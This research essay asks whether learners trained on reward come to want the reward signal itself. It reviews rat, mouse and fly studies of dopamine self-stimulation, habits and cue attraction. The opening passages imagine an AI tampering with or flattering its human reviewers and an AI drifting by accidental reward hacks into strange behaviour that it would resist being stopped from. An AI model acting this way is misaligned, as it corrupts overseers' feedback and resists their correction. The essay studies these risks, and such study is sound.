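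An AI that wants approval may still not want to tamper with the people who give it. It might value the verdict its reviewers would reach by their present methods, or it might value whatever verdict they actually give, including one it has forced. Both possibilities predict every reward perfectly until the AI first interferes with its reviewers, so before then training produces no error that would favour one over the other. The shared-error calculation explains how an AI could come to value satisfying its reviewers more than honesty, but not which of these two forms the desire would take.

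Byrnes makes the same point about the button on the wall. An AI that has learned to want the button pressed may understand that a wire runs from it and that shorting the wire would produce the same reward. But it judges that plan with its present value function, which rates a working button highly, and shorting the wire would break the button and make the AI stop caring about it. A reader objected that this result depends on the AI being clever enough but not too clever. A stupid AI would be happy with a video of the button, a cleverer one would want the real button, and one a little cleverer still would follow the wire to the reward. Byrnes replied that cleverness improves the AI's beliefs about the wire without changing its values, just as understanding how a drug works doesn't make someone an addict.

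That reply holds for reward hacks the AI knows about in advance, if values change only through rewards the AI has experienced, but it doesn't cover hacks the AI finds by accident. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI finds films of happy people rewarding and starts to make its own. While adjusting the settings, it finds that a certain odd texture makes a film even more rewarding, because the texture falsely triggers the part of the reward function that recognises happiness. The AI was aiming for one film and got a slightly different one that scored higher, so next time it aims for that. After enough rounds, it is making films of strange textures and would resist anyone who tried to stop it. It never planned to deceive its reward function, and there was no clear first step, like a first cigarette, for it to refuse.

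Whether a learner goes from tracking reward to controlling it therefore depends largely on whether it has already gained something by influencing the reward process, even slightly and by chance. An AI with human reviewers probably has, because a little flattery often works. But an animal seldom gets its reward signal without the event that normally causes it, unless a drug or an experimenter provides the signal.

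## Do animals work for the reward signal itself?

Experimenters first gave animals something like a reward signal without a reward event in the 1950s. The psychologist James Olds put a wire into a rat's brain and sent quarter-second bursts of current through it while the rat explored an open space. Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst, according to *James Olds* (1999), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner reported that the current could reinforce behaviour, as food does.

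*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats stepped on a pedal in a test box. When the pedal did nothing, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current to certain parts of the brain, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, and in one part of the midbrain it reached 7,000. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

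To test whether this was only a compulsion caused by being shut in a small box with a pedal, Olds had hungry rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. The rats had received no current since the day before, so they must have remembered where to get it. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to get more stimulation. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to get the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to get food.

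These rats were working for current, which may not be the same as working for dopamine. The fibres of dopamine neurons are very thin and have no insulating sheath, so weak currents mostly excite other fibres. For decades the leading theory was that those other fibres excite the dopamine neurons. Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020) challenge this theory in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path*, using a drug that makes released dopamine last longer. The drug changed how hard rats worked for direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons, but an earlier study had found a different change when rats worked for electrical stimulation. They propose that dopamine neurons and the other fibres are parallel routes to reward. If so, the rats in the early experiments may have been seeking something other than a dopamine signal.

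### Mice that switch on their own dopamine neurons

Optogenetics largely removes this uncertainty. Experimenters add a gene for a light-sensitive protein to the dopamine neurons, then make those neurons fire by shining light through a fibre in the brain. In *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (2012), Kim, Baratta and colleagues gave mice a single 200-millisecond flash after each nose poke, about as long as dopamine neurons respond to a natural reward. Six mice learned to poke for the flash, but mice with the protein in only a few neurons did not.

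In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013), mice pressed a lever for five seconds of light, flashing 50 times per second, that stimulated their dopamine neurons. They pressed just as much in a second hour as in the first, so they didn't become sated as they would with food. When each stimulation required three presses and then five instead of one, the mice pressed more and earned as many stimulations as before. When the light came only if they left the lever alone, they pressed less.

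The mice seem to pursue the reward signal itself. They get no food or water for their work, and they change their behaviour when the way to get the signal changes. The experiments are real versions of the thought experiment in which a rat has a second lever that stimulates its dopamine neurons.

But a reward-modulated local rule could produce much of this pressing in an animal that did not know what the lever did, because the pulse comes just after the press. An artificial pulse may also strengthen the synapses that drive pressing for longer than food does. Suppose a pellet is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the eligibility trace is still at full strength when the pellet arrives. If the rat's expectation rises by a fifth of the error each time, the errors are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, which never add up to more than 5, so the synapse gains at most 0.5. If light instead produces an error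 signal of 1 after every press, the synapse gains 10 over a hundred presses. The rat may learn to expect the light as well, which would reduce the difference.

If pressing came only from this process, it should be vigorous when every press is rewarded and fall off when most are not. Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014) reported this pattern in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons potentiates the initiation of conditioned approach behavior*. Their mice pressed more than 200 times in five minutes for brief trains of light at 25 Hz. Five minutes after the light stopped working, they were pressing fewer than 50 times per five minutes, a much faster decline than is usual with food.

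Ilango and colleagues also trained six mice to press 15 times for each food pellet, and the mice pressed about 150 times every five minutes. When 15 presses earned a train of light stimulation instead, pressing collapsed, even when the required number of presses was raised gradually. Ilango and colleagues conclude that stimulation boosts the start of pressing for less than a second and creates little lasting motivation. The comparison somewhat favors food, because the mice were hungry when they worked for food but not deprived of anything when they worked for light.

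Rossi and colleagues' mice did keep working at five presses per stimulation, perhaps because their light was faster and lasted much longer. But another result from the same mice is hard to explain if they simply wanted dopamine. When the light stayed on for as long as a mouse held the lever down, four mice learned to hold it for less time. Rossi and colleagues infer that the stimulation was not an immediate pleasure that the mice wanted to prolong, though they could not rule out a delayed pleasure or one caused by a change in dopamine, such as a sudden drop.

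Experimenters can't tell from any of these pressing rates whether the animal expects the stimulation. They need to see what it does when no stimulation comes. Olds's maze was a test of this kind, but it used electrical current.

### Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer

Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) used a more exact test, called Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency*. In the standard version, a rat first learns that one sound comes before grain pellets and another before sugar, whatever the rat does. Next, with the sounds off, it learns that the left lever produces grain and the right lever produces sugar. Finally, the experimenter plays each sound while both levers are available, and gives no rewards.

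If the grain sound makes the rat press the grain lever in particular, this is called specific transfer. The rat has never earned anything by pressing a lever during that sound, so training can't have linked the sound to the lever directly. They are linked only through grain, which suggests that the sound makes the rat think of grain and that this thought guides its choice of lever. If the sound makes the rat press both levers more, this is called general transfer, which requires only that the rat has learned that the sound means something good.

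Millard and colleagues replaced one of the foods with dopamine stimulation. Eleven rats learned that one sound came before sugar pellets and another came before one second of light pulses that stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region. Six rats received the light at 20 Hz. These neurons typically fire at 10 to 20 Hz for 0.3 to 0.6 seconds when something unexpected happens, so the 20 Hz stimulation resembled a natural prediction error but lasted longer. The other five rats received the light at 50 Hz, which is faster than the natural rate but common in self-stimulation experiments.

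The rats then had eight days of lever training, with one lever for sugar and another for light. For the first two days, every press brought a reward. For the next three, an average of one press in five did, and after that one in ten. All the rats kept working for sugar, and the 50 Hz rats worked about as hard for light. The 20 Hz rats pressed for light when every press was rewarded, but they didn't keep it up once each reward took several presses.

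| | Light at 20 Hz (6 rats) | Light at 50 Hz (5 rats) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing for light when every press pays | Yes | Yes |
| Pressing for light at five or ten presses each | Weak | About as strong as for sugar |
| Effect of the sugar sound | More pressing on the sugar lever | More pressing on the sugar lever |
| Effect of the light sound | No increase on either lever | More pressing on the light lever |

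The 50 Hz rats therefore expected the stimulation as an outcome distinct from sugar, and they acted on that expectation. Of the optogenetic experiments, this one comes closest to showing that an animal can be a reward seeker in the broad sense. The evidence would be stronger if devaluing the stimulation also made the rats press less. Millard and colleagues describe the stimulation as a sensory event that the rats found rewarding. Animals can notice such events, since mice in *Optoception* learned to use optogenetic stimulation of several brain areas as a cue, including stimulation that they would not press a lever to get.

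Stimulating the dopamine neurons with 20 Hz light did affect learning. Millard and colleagues tested this in nine other rats with a blocking experiment. They added new, redundant sounds to cue lights that already predicted food, and for one of the sounds they stimulated the neurons at 20 Hz as the food arrived. The rats later spent more time at the food port during that sound than during the other. After Millard and colleagues paired that food with illness, the rats spent less time there, so they had learned which food the sound predicted.

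The difference between the two sounds was barely significant, with p = 0.047 on a one-tailed test, and would be about 0.09 on a two-tailed test. But the earlier experiments in which stimulation made rats learn about a redundant cue support the same conclusion, so the result is probably right. It fits Turner's view of reward well. A dopamine signal of roughly natural strength taught the rats about food, but other rats would do very little work to get such a signal for its own sake.

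### Is the natural signal only a weak reward?

The groups were small, with six and five rats, but they differed greatly in how much they pressed for light, and a new set of rats that worked for either 20 Hz light or food gave the same result. The effects of the two frequencies on the brain are a bigger problem.

Millard and colleagues recorded seven dopamine neurons and found that the two light trains produced about the same number of nerve impulses, but the 50 Hz train produced them sooner. In three rats, they also measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. The 50 Hz train and a food pellet each caused more release than the 20 Hz train. The amounts released by the pellet and the 50 Hz train were not detectably different, although the release lasted longer with the pellet. So even though 50 Hz is an unnatural firing rate for these neurons, the 50 Hz train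 was closer than the 20 Hz train to food in how much dopamine it released.

The 20 Hz rats may have been choosing between a large reward and a small one, just as a rat might press ten times for a pellet but not for a crumb. Researchers disagree about which frequency matches a natural reward. *Mobilization of endocannabinoids by midbrain dopamine neurons* used light at 30 Hz to make dopamine release resemble the response to a reward. Wolff and Saunders (2024), in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, expect one second at 20 Hz to release about as much dopamine as sucrose does.

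One could settle this by giving rats a food reward so small that it released no more dopamine than the 20 Hz light train. If they worked and showed transfer for the food but not for the light, the weakness of the stimulation would not explain Millard and colleagues' result. The missing transfer at 20 Hz adds little evidence on its own, because a rat that has mostly stopped pressing a lever has had less chance to learn what the lever does and has less reason to return to it.

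Other experiments show that animals will work a fair amount for stimulation of about this strength. Millard and colleagues' own 20 Hz rats made very many nose pokes when every poke triggered stimulation. Wolff and Saunders gave untrained rats the same one-second train at 20 Hz, with no light or tone to mark it, and these rats poked more than control rats. With a light and a tone, rats poked far more, in some cases thousands of times an hour. In both experiments, every poke made while stimulation was off triggered it, so the results do not contradict what Millard and colleagues saw when each stimulation required more pokes.

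The results from Kim and colleagues' mice are harder to reconcile with it. After the first 20 pokes of each session, the number of pokes needed to earn a flash kept rising, and the most that the mice made for a single flash averaged between 4 and 20. Wolff and Saunders also cite *From Prediction to Action* (Fraser, Pribut and colleagues, 2023), in which rats completed a chain of actions to stimulate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, and worked harder when cues accompanied the stimulation. Cues may matter for Millard and colleagues' comparison, because their rats could hear the dispenser turn when they earned a pellet. The light came with no similar cue, though the 50 Hz rats still worked for it.

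Pan, Coddington and Dudman (2021), in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction*, matched the strength of their stimulation to natural dopamine activity and found that it could be enough to start and maintain reward seeking. This makes Millard and colleagues' conclusion that 20 Hz stimulation can drive learning but is not itself a reward too strong. The evidence better supports a difference of degree, in which animals will work a little for a dopamine burst of natural size, especially if something marks its arrival, and a large enough burst can become a goal that competes with food.

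### Flies that approached a shock

In *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences*, Jovanoski, Duquenoy and colleagues (2023) tested how much punishment fruit flies would put up with. They gave hungry flies one odour alone and another together with red light, which switched on a group of neurons that included about 130 dopamine neurons, most of them reward-related. The flies then chose between two arms of a maze, one for each odour. The arm with the light-paired odour also delivered a 1.5-second, 90-volt shock every five seconds.

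About half of the flies went to the arm with the shocks, whether the test lasted 15, 30 or 60 seconds. That is the share expected if they chose at random. Untrained flies strongly avoided the shocks, so the pull of the odour roughly cancelled out the shocks. Flies that had learned to associate the odour with sugar avoided that arm more and more as the test got longer.

Activating a smaller group of dopamine neurons had much the same effect. When Jovanoski and colleagues retested these flies, again about half went to the shocked arm, including flies that had just been there. In another test, hungry flies could choose between the light-paired odour with plain paper and the other odour with dried sugar. Most went to the light-paired odour. Flies trained with sugar instead of light split evenly between the arms.

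Part of the explanation is that the light made the flies care less about other things. After two minutes of light with no odour, flies were worse at avoiding shocks, and hungry flies were less drawn to sugar. The effect on shock avoidance was still present ten minutes later but gone within an hour. Flies in the main experiment took their test immediately after training, so some may have entered the shocked arm because the shocks bothered them less. Two minutes of real sugar did not reduce shock avoidance.

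Something similar may happen in mammals. In *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning causes enduring punishment insensitivity*, experimenters activated rats' dopamine neurons during the first sessions in which a lever gave shocks. On later days without this activation, the rats used that lever more than other rats did and received many more shocks. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, mice stimulated their own dopamine neurons at 20 Hz, and every third stimulation came with a foot shock. Some mice soon stimulated themselves less, while others continued. The two groups had worked about equally hard for the stimulation when it required more effort, so how hard an animal will work for stimulation may not predict how much pain it will accept.

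Unlike the mice, the flies did not have to do anything to get the signal. During training, the light came on while a fly was in the odour, whatever it was doing, and during the test the light never came on. A fly that had learned only that this odour was good would go to it as readily as a fly that expected its dopamine neurons to fire. Jovanoski and colleagues write that the flies were seeking the reward of having these neurons stimulated, but the experiment cannot distinguish this from an attraction to the odour. A transfer test like Millard and colleagues' could help, if flies can learn the task.

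The flies might also have expected ordinary rewards. Jovanoski and colleagues traced 1,718 neurons, from many parts of the brain, that feed into the dopamine neurons in the smaller group. Different dopamine neurons respond to different things, such as sugar or water, and the researchers suggest that switching them all on at once conveys the value of several rewards together. The odour might then attract a fly as if it led to both food and water, without the fly expecting the signal itself.

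### Drugs and electrodes in people

People can reach the same system with addictive drugs. Many of these drugs increase dopamine release in the striatum, which plays a key role in drug use, craving and relapse (Poisson, Engel and Saunders, 2021, *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*), so taking them is in effect wireheading.

It is less clear that drug users are seeking the signal. Millard and colleagues suggest that people with addictions seek a specific sensory experience, as the 50 Hz rats seemed to, rather than taking the drug because the cues and actions associated with it have become valuable. Five rats are weak evidence for that claim. Drugs also act for minutes or hours, whereas a prediction error lasts a fraction of a second, and they have other effects that people may want, such as relief from withdrawal. Someone who wants a high wants a feeling, and may know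 nothing about dopamine. Wanting that feeling would count as one of Byrnes's wireheading drives, but it would not show that the person wants the signal that changes their synapses.

People can at least describe what they are after. In the early 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath, whose experiments later drew severe ethical criticism, gave two patients buttons that stimulated different places in their brains. One patient said that his favourite button made him feel good, as if he were building up to orgasm. The other most often pressed a button that made him irritable, even though another was more pleasant. He said that it made him feel he was about to remember something, and that he kept pressing to bring the memory into focus.

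In 1986, doctors described a woman with an electrode implanted for chronic pain who stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and her family. These are only three patients, and their electrodes, like Olds's, would have excited many kinds of neuron. But the patient who pressed for a memory is a good reason not to infer too much from how often a rat presses, because if he had been unable to speak, an observer would probably have concluded that he enjoyed that button most.

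### When the reward channel is within reach

None of these animals sought its reward signal before experiencing it. Olds's rats first stepped on the pedal by accident, and Jovanoski and colleagues' flies received the light without doing anything. This fits Turner's advice to keep a young robot away from its reward button, and Byrnes's view that learning about a drug does not make anyone an addict. Once an animal has experienced the signal, it can learn very quickly. With the best electrode positions, Olds's rats were pressing the pedal steadily within a minute or two.

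How much a learner gives up for the signal seems to depend on how strong the signal can get. A rat that gets its dopamine only by eating can't get a much larger pulse than food produces. Direct access to the signal removes this limit, and in these experiments the stronger stimulation competed with food. An AI system that could write to its training reward might be able to set it to any number the code accepted, far above any reward it had received from its tasks.

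The flies also raise a problem for Byrnes's hope that other desires would balance a weak wireheading drive. Stimulating the flies' reward neurons temporarily weakened the responses to shock and hunger that should have held the flies back. Whether an artificial learner would have the same weakness depends on how it is built. A reward signal that only changes connections would not immediately weaken the learner's other motives, but it could still train them away over time.

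Cutting off the reward signal may undo some of this behavior. Ilango and colleagues' mice mostly stopped pressing within minutes of the light stimulation ending, although five free bursts were enough to start them again. In Wolff and Saunders's experiment, rats that had learned with a light and a tone as cues also poked much less once the stimulation and cues stopped, but over five days without either, they still poked more than rats that had learned without cues.

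## Do reward-trained animals pursue outcomes, cues or habits?

Few animals are given a lever that stimulates their dopamine neurons. Most can get the reward signal only by earning food or water, so their behavior in training is consistent with several motives. To separate these motives, experimenters change how good the food is or what the animal's body needs, then watch what the animal does before it can learn anything new from the consequences.

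### Making the food unpleasant

The best-known method is outcome devaluation, which experimenters used on mice by letting them fill up on the food they had been earning. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and the others averse to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again but got no food for it, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the others. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

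The test has to leave out the food because, if pressing still brought pellets, a rat could find them disgusting and gradually stop without ever expecting anything from the lever. In this test, no press had ever led to a disgusting pellet. A three-factor rule could not have weakened the pressing directly, because the traces at the synapses that drive it had faded long before the rats fell ill. The rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are bad. The drop in pressing is good evidence that they were pressing for the pellets or for the dopamine that pellets release.

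If a rat would now refuse the pellet it learned to press a lever for, but presses as often as before, the pressing is probably a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes rats that behave this way.

A rat that has learned that a food makes it ill may still work for that food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water and then had a single injection that made them ill. The rats later pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again after the illness. Other experiments had found a drop in responding without this second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close an action was to the reward, so they trained rats to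 perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the illness, the rats did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In a follow-up, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action too.

So for the earlier action, the rats seem to have relied on a stored value that only another taste could change. Byrnes's planner has the same limitation.

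### How habits form and how they lapse

With enough practice, animals can keep pressing for a food after it has been devalued. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice trained on a schedule that rewarded the first press after a wait averaging 30 seconds. Mice that had trained on this schedule for only two days pressed less after filling up on the food they had been earning, but mice that had trained on it for seven days pressed about as much as they did after filling up on a different flavour.

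The experimenters then reversed the task. Food arrived by itself every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. The seven-day mice pressed more than the two-day mice, so they got less food. This reversal is stronger evidence than the devaluation test that the seven-day mice were not pressing to get reward, because pressing postponed both the food and the dopamine. They may not have noticed the change, but that would also suggest that the results of pressing had little influence on them. When the experimenters suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, an area long linked to habits, seven-day mice again responded to devaluation and to the reversed task.

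The amount of practice only partly explains whether a behavior becomes a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* reports that about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit in rats that are free to press at any time. But rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, and got none in about half of the tones, were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. When every tone brought at least one pellet, rats with the same number of rewarded presses formed a habit. The review proposes that animals stop paying attention to their actions once the reward becomes predictable.

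Some results don't fit the usual progression from goal-directed action to habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after free access to alcohol. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were sensitive to devaluation after 16 sessions but not after two or eight, so the response looked like a habit at first and became goal-directed later.

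Habits can also lapse. In several experiments from the review's laboratory, rats that had stopped responding to devaluation became sensitive to it again after one session with a different kind of pellet, or after an unexpected meal of another food just before the test. Moving a rat to a different box had the same effect. These rats had evidently kept their knowledge of what the lever produced, even while it did not visibly affect their pressing.

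Habits have been much harder to create in people. One well-known experiment found that three days of practice made people insensitive to devaluation, while one day did not. Several attempts to repeat it failed, including those in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Many participants in the later studies kept responding after either amount of practice, and some researchers concluded that one day had been enough to form a habit.

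*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. The participants had eaten one of the two snacks they were working for until they supposedly no longer wanted it, but they did not have to eat their winnings immediately, so they may still have wanted that snack for later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead, and devalued one of the rewards by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, practising for three days instead of one made no difference, and most stopped responding for the reward that now cost them money. Those who kept responding were more likely to have misunderstood the change.

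A drop in responding is stronger evidence for a goal than unchanged responding is for a habit, because the experimenter may have failed to make the outcome unpleasant. The reversed task in mice avoids this problem because it does not make the food any less appealing.

### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

Habits could form because reward prediction errors keep strengthening whatever the animal has just done. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) found evidence for another route, in which dopamine strengthens an action simply because the animal has taken it. Mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, then went to a port on the left or right. The pitch indicated which side had the reward.

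Greenstreet and colleagues recorded dopamine release in the tail of the striatum, its rear part. Release rose when a mouse turned away from the recorded side, and rose more when the movement was less predictable. They call this an action prediction error, meaning the action taken minus how strongly the situation predicted it. The response shrank as the mice learned, and changes in how fast or how sharply they turned did not account for the decline. Dopamine in the ventral striatum, at the front and underside, behaved very differently.

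| | Tail of the striatum | Ventral striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Reward larger or smaller than expected | No significant change | Changes like a reward prediction error |
| Mouse learns which way to go for a sound | Response to the movement shrinks | Response to the sound grows |
| White noise replaces a familiar sound | Response to the movement grows | Response to the sound shrinks |
| Stimulation as the mouse chooses a side after a sound | Mouse comes to choose that side more often | No significant effect |
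| Stimulation at one port when the mouse can choose freely | No preference for that port | Mouse prefers that port |

Stimulating the tail changed what the mice learned. A bias toward one side built up over the session, but a burst did not push a mouse to that side on the trial when it occurred. The mice neither preferred nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation. So this dopamine signal can train a mouse that has no apparent desire for it, whereas animals will press levers to get stimulation of some other dopamine neurons.

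Such a signal can't discover which actions bring reward. A simplified version of the rule shows why. Let h be the strength with which the tail predicts a left turn after a high tone, and let a be 1 if the mouse turns left and 0 if it turns right. After each trial,

Δh = α(a − h)

where α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1 and h is 0.5, a left turn raises h by 0.05 and a right turn lowers it by 0.05. A mouse that turns at random will therefore, on average, learn nothing, even if every left turn earns a reward. But suppose another part of the brain has learned from reward and now makes the mouse turn left after 90% of high tones. The average change in h is then 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.04, and h climbs towards 0.9. The tail has learned the rewarded action, although reward appears nowhere in its rule.

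Greenstreet and colleagues' full model has both parts. It never learned the task from the action signal alone. It did learn from the reward signal alone, and learned faster with both. Control then passed from the reward-trained part to the tail of the striatum, because the researchers built in the assumption that what the reward-trained part has learned about actions fades once rewards are well predicted. The results in mice fit this pattern. Interfering with the output neurons of the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but increasingly disrupted choices once the mice were correct more than about 65% of the time. Mice that had lost the dopamine supply to this region before training learned more slowly and never did as well.

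The interpretation is incomplete. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats such as puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses to threats in the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of neurons might carry the two signals. The connection to devaluation comes from earlier models of habit, in which an action stored through repetition persists after its outcome loses value, and not from a test on these mice. Still, this is a clear example of a reward-shaped disposition, because reward determined which turns the mice repeated, while the signal that stored the turns carried no measurable information about reward.

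### Cues that become attractive

Animals can also come to want something that merely accompanies the reward. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, showed rats a lever for eight seconds and then delivered food elsewhere in the box, whatever the rats did. When the lever appeared, some rats, called goal-trackers, learned to go to the food tray, while others, called sign-trackers, went to the lever and handled it until the food arrived. Both kinds learned equally fast, so the lever predicted food equally well for both. In a later test without food, both kinds poked their noses into a port to make the lever appear, but the lever was a stronger incentive for the sign-trackers.

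Over six days of training, the sign-trackers' dopamine release at the lever grew and their release at the food shrank, as the prediction-error account requires. The goal-trackers kept releasing dopamine at the food, even though they had clearly learned to expect it. Flagel and colleagues also gave other rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors during seven training sessions, then tested them without it in an eighth. The sign-trackers had not learned to approach the lever, but the goal-trackers went to the tray as readily as rats that had never had the drug.

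This evidence suggests that the dopamine signal trained some rats to be attracted to a metal lever. Learning where to expect food probably also depends on dopamine to some extent, although other rats in the study seemed to learn this without the signal. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* found that blocking D1 dopamine receptors impaired both kinds of learning, while D2 receptors were necessary only for learning to approach the lever (sign-tracking). Both studies still suggest that sign-tracking depends more on dopamine. A recent review, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, concludes that dopamine release reflects how attractive a cue has become better than it reflects how well the cue predicts reward.

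Sign-trackers gain nothing by handling the lever, since the food comes anyway, and they may not even be doing it for the food. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats kept approaching the lever after the food had lost its value. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* cites other studies in which sign-trackers were less sensitive to devaluation, but also one that disputes this. If the result holds, these rats have come to want the cue for its own sake.

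### Wanting salt for the first time

In sign-tracking, an animal wants a cue because it has come before rewards. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a desire with no such history. The researchers taught rats that when one lever came out of the wall, water about three times as salty as the sea would be squirted into their mouths. A second lever came before sugar water, and nothing followed a third. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

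Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared, but no salt water followed. The rats approached the lever at once, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before, so the shortage had not just made them more active or fonder of levers in general. When the rats later recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the very salty water since the day of the test.

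The rats were drawn to the lever before they had tasted the salt again and found it pleasant, so the lever's value was not only a record of past experience. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain works out a cue's attractiveness when the animal meets it, by combining what the cue predicts with the body's current state. The need for salt comes from evolution, not from the rats' training. Reward-modulated learning could not have produced the attraction, because the lever had only ever been followed by disgust.

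The experiment is also a problem for a simple version of Byrnes's planner whose scores change only after new rewards, because that planner would have avoided the lever on the first presentation. To match the rats, it would need to take the body's needs into account when it scored a plan. The result seems to conflict with the finding that rats stopped pulling a chain for sugar water only after tasting it again. But approaching a cue is a simpler response than performing the first of two actions for a reward, and Balleine and colleagues had already found that actions closer to the reward adjust without another taste. The result is harder to reconcile with sign-tracking that survives devaluation, since rats approach a lever in both cases. A bodily need may affect cues more directly than an aversion to one food does, but neither study tests this.

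### Learning what predicts what

A rat that wants the lever when short of salt must have learned that the lever predicts salt, not just that it predicts something bad. Costa and colleagues recorded dopamine prediction errors for neutral cues, which suggests that dopamine helps with this kind of learning too. They presented rats with the cues in pairs, A followed by B and C followed by D, with no reward. Dopamine release fell for all four cues as they became familiar, but it fell further for B and D, which the rats could predict.

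Familiarity alone can't explain the difference. When Costa and colleagues reversed the order of the cues for a second group of rats, the responses to B and D returned immediately, because they now came without warning. For a third group, they swapped the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. All the cues were familiar and the same two still came second, but dopamine release at the second cue rose again. The signal therefore depended on which cue the rats expected.

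These links later guided behaviour. After cue B had come before food, rats checked the food port more during A than during C, although neither A nor C had ever come directly before food. The recording sites that had shown errors about neutral cues also showed ordinary reward prediction errors while the rats learned about B. But in the final test, dopamine release in the control rats did not differ between A and C, even though their behaviour did.

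Costa and colleagues consider it unlikely that new cues are themselves rewarding, an assumption that would allow dopamine to still be equated with reward. If the cues were rewarding, dopamine release at A and C would have grown with training, as it later did for B. Earlier work also found that rats will not work to get cues trained in this way. Given this and the results from the tail of the striatum, we can't safely assume that when dopamine trains an animal to do or expect something, the animal has learned to do so for reward. Some dopamine signals seem to help an animal learn which events follow which, and others seem to help it learn what it usually does.

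### Several motives in one animal

Bouton, who wrote the review of habits, recalls setting out for the grocery store one Sunday and realising on the way that the car was heading for the laboratory. The habit of driving to work and the goal of buying groceries existed in the same person, and noticing the mistake was enough to switch from the habit to the goal. The rats whose habits lapsed in a new box show the same thing under controlled conditions. In sign-tracking, animals are also attracted to cues, and this attraction is neither a fixed movement nor clearly a desire for the food.

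Habits are the best evidence for Turner's view that reward builds dispositions without making reward the goal. A mouse that keeps pressing when each press delays its food is repeating an action that reward once strengthened. Attraction to cues also fits Turner's view, since the rats came to value an object that training had only associated with reward. It fits Byrnes's account equally well, in which credit goes to whatever noticeable thing predicted the reward.

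Goal-directed pressing gives Turner's view less support. A rat that stops pressing because its pellets have become disgusting was pressing to get the pellets it expected, so it is a reward seeker in the broad sense if "reward" means the pellets. Byrnes's view explains this best, because this rat differs from one that presses from habit in using a prediction about the outcome to choose. The salt experiment also supports Byrnes's emphasis on how the animal evaluates its options, though it shows that their value doesn't come only from past reward.

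None of these experiments shows an animal pursuing reward in general, which is what the selection argument predicts a sufficiently capable learner with sufficiently varied training would do. But they are a weak test of that argument, because most of the animals learned one or two simple tasks for one or two foods. In that setting, a general desire for reward would have had little advantage over a desire for those foods.

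The results also affect where one should test for a goal, because Bouton's overtrained rats appeared to act out of habit rather than for a goal in the box where the habit had formed, but not when tested elsewhere.

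## Does it matter that the learning rule is local?

The animals in these experiments probably learn with reward-modulated local rules, whereas language models learn by backpropagation. Backpropagation works backwards from a network's output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would have changed that output. If reward-seeking depends on which method a system uses, we can infer little about language models from experiments on rats.

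### One signal shared by many neurons

Both methods can follow the slope of expected reward. A local rule follows it only on average, because every synapse receives the same signal, which also reflects what all the other neurons did.

Suppose that each of N neurons fires on half of all trials and adds 1 to the reward when it fires. Williams's rule multiplies the reward's deviation from its average by the deviation of a neuron's output from its own average. The neuron's own effect on the reward contributes 0.25 to this product on every trial. The other neurons contribute a random amount that averages zero and has a typical size of 0.25 × √(N − 1).

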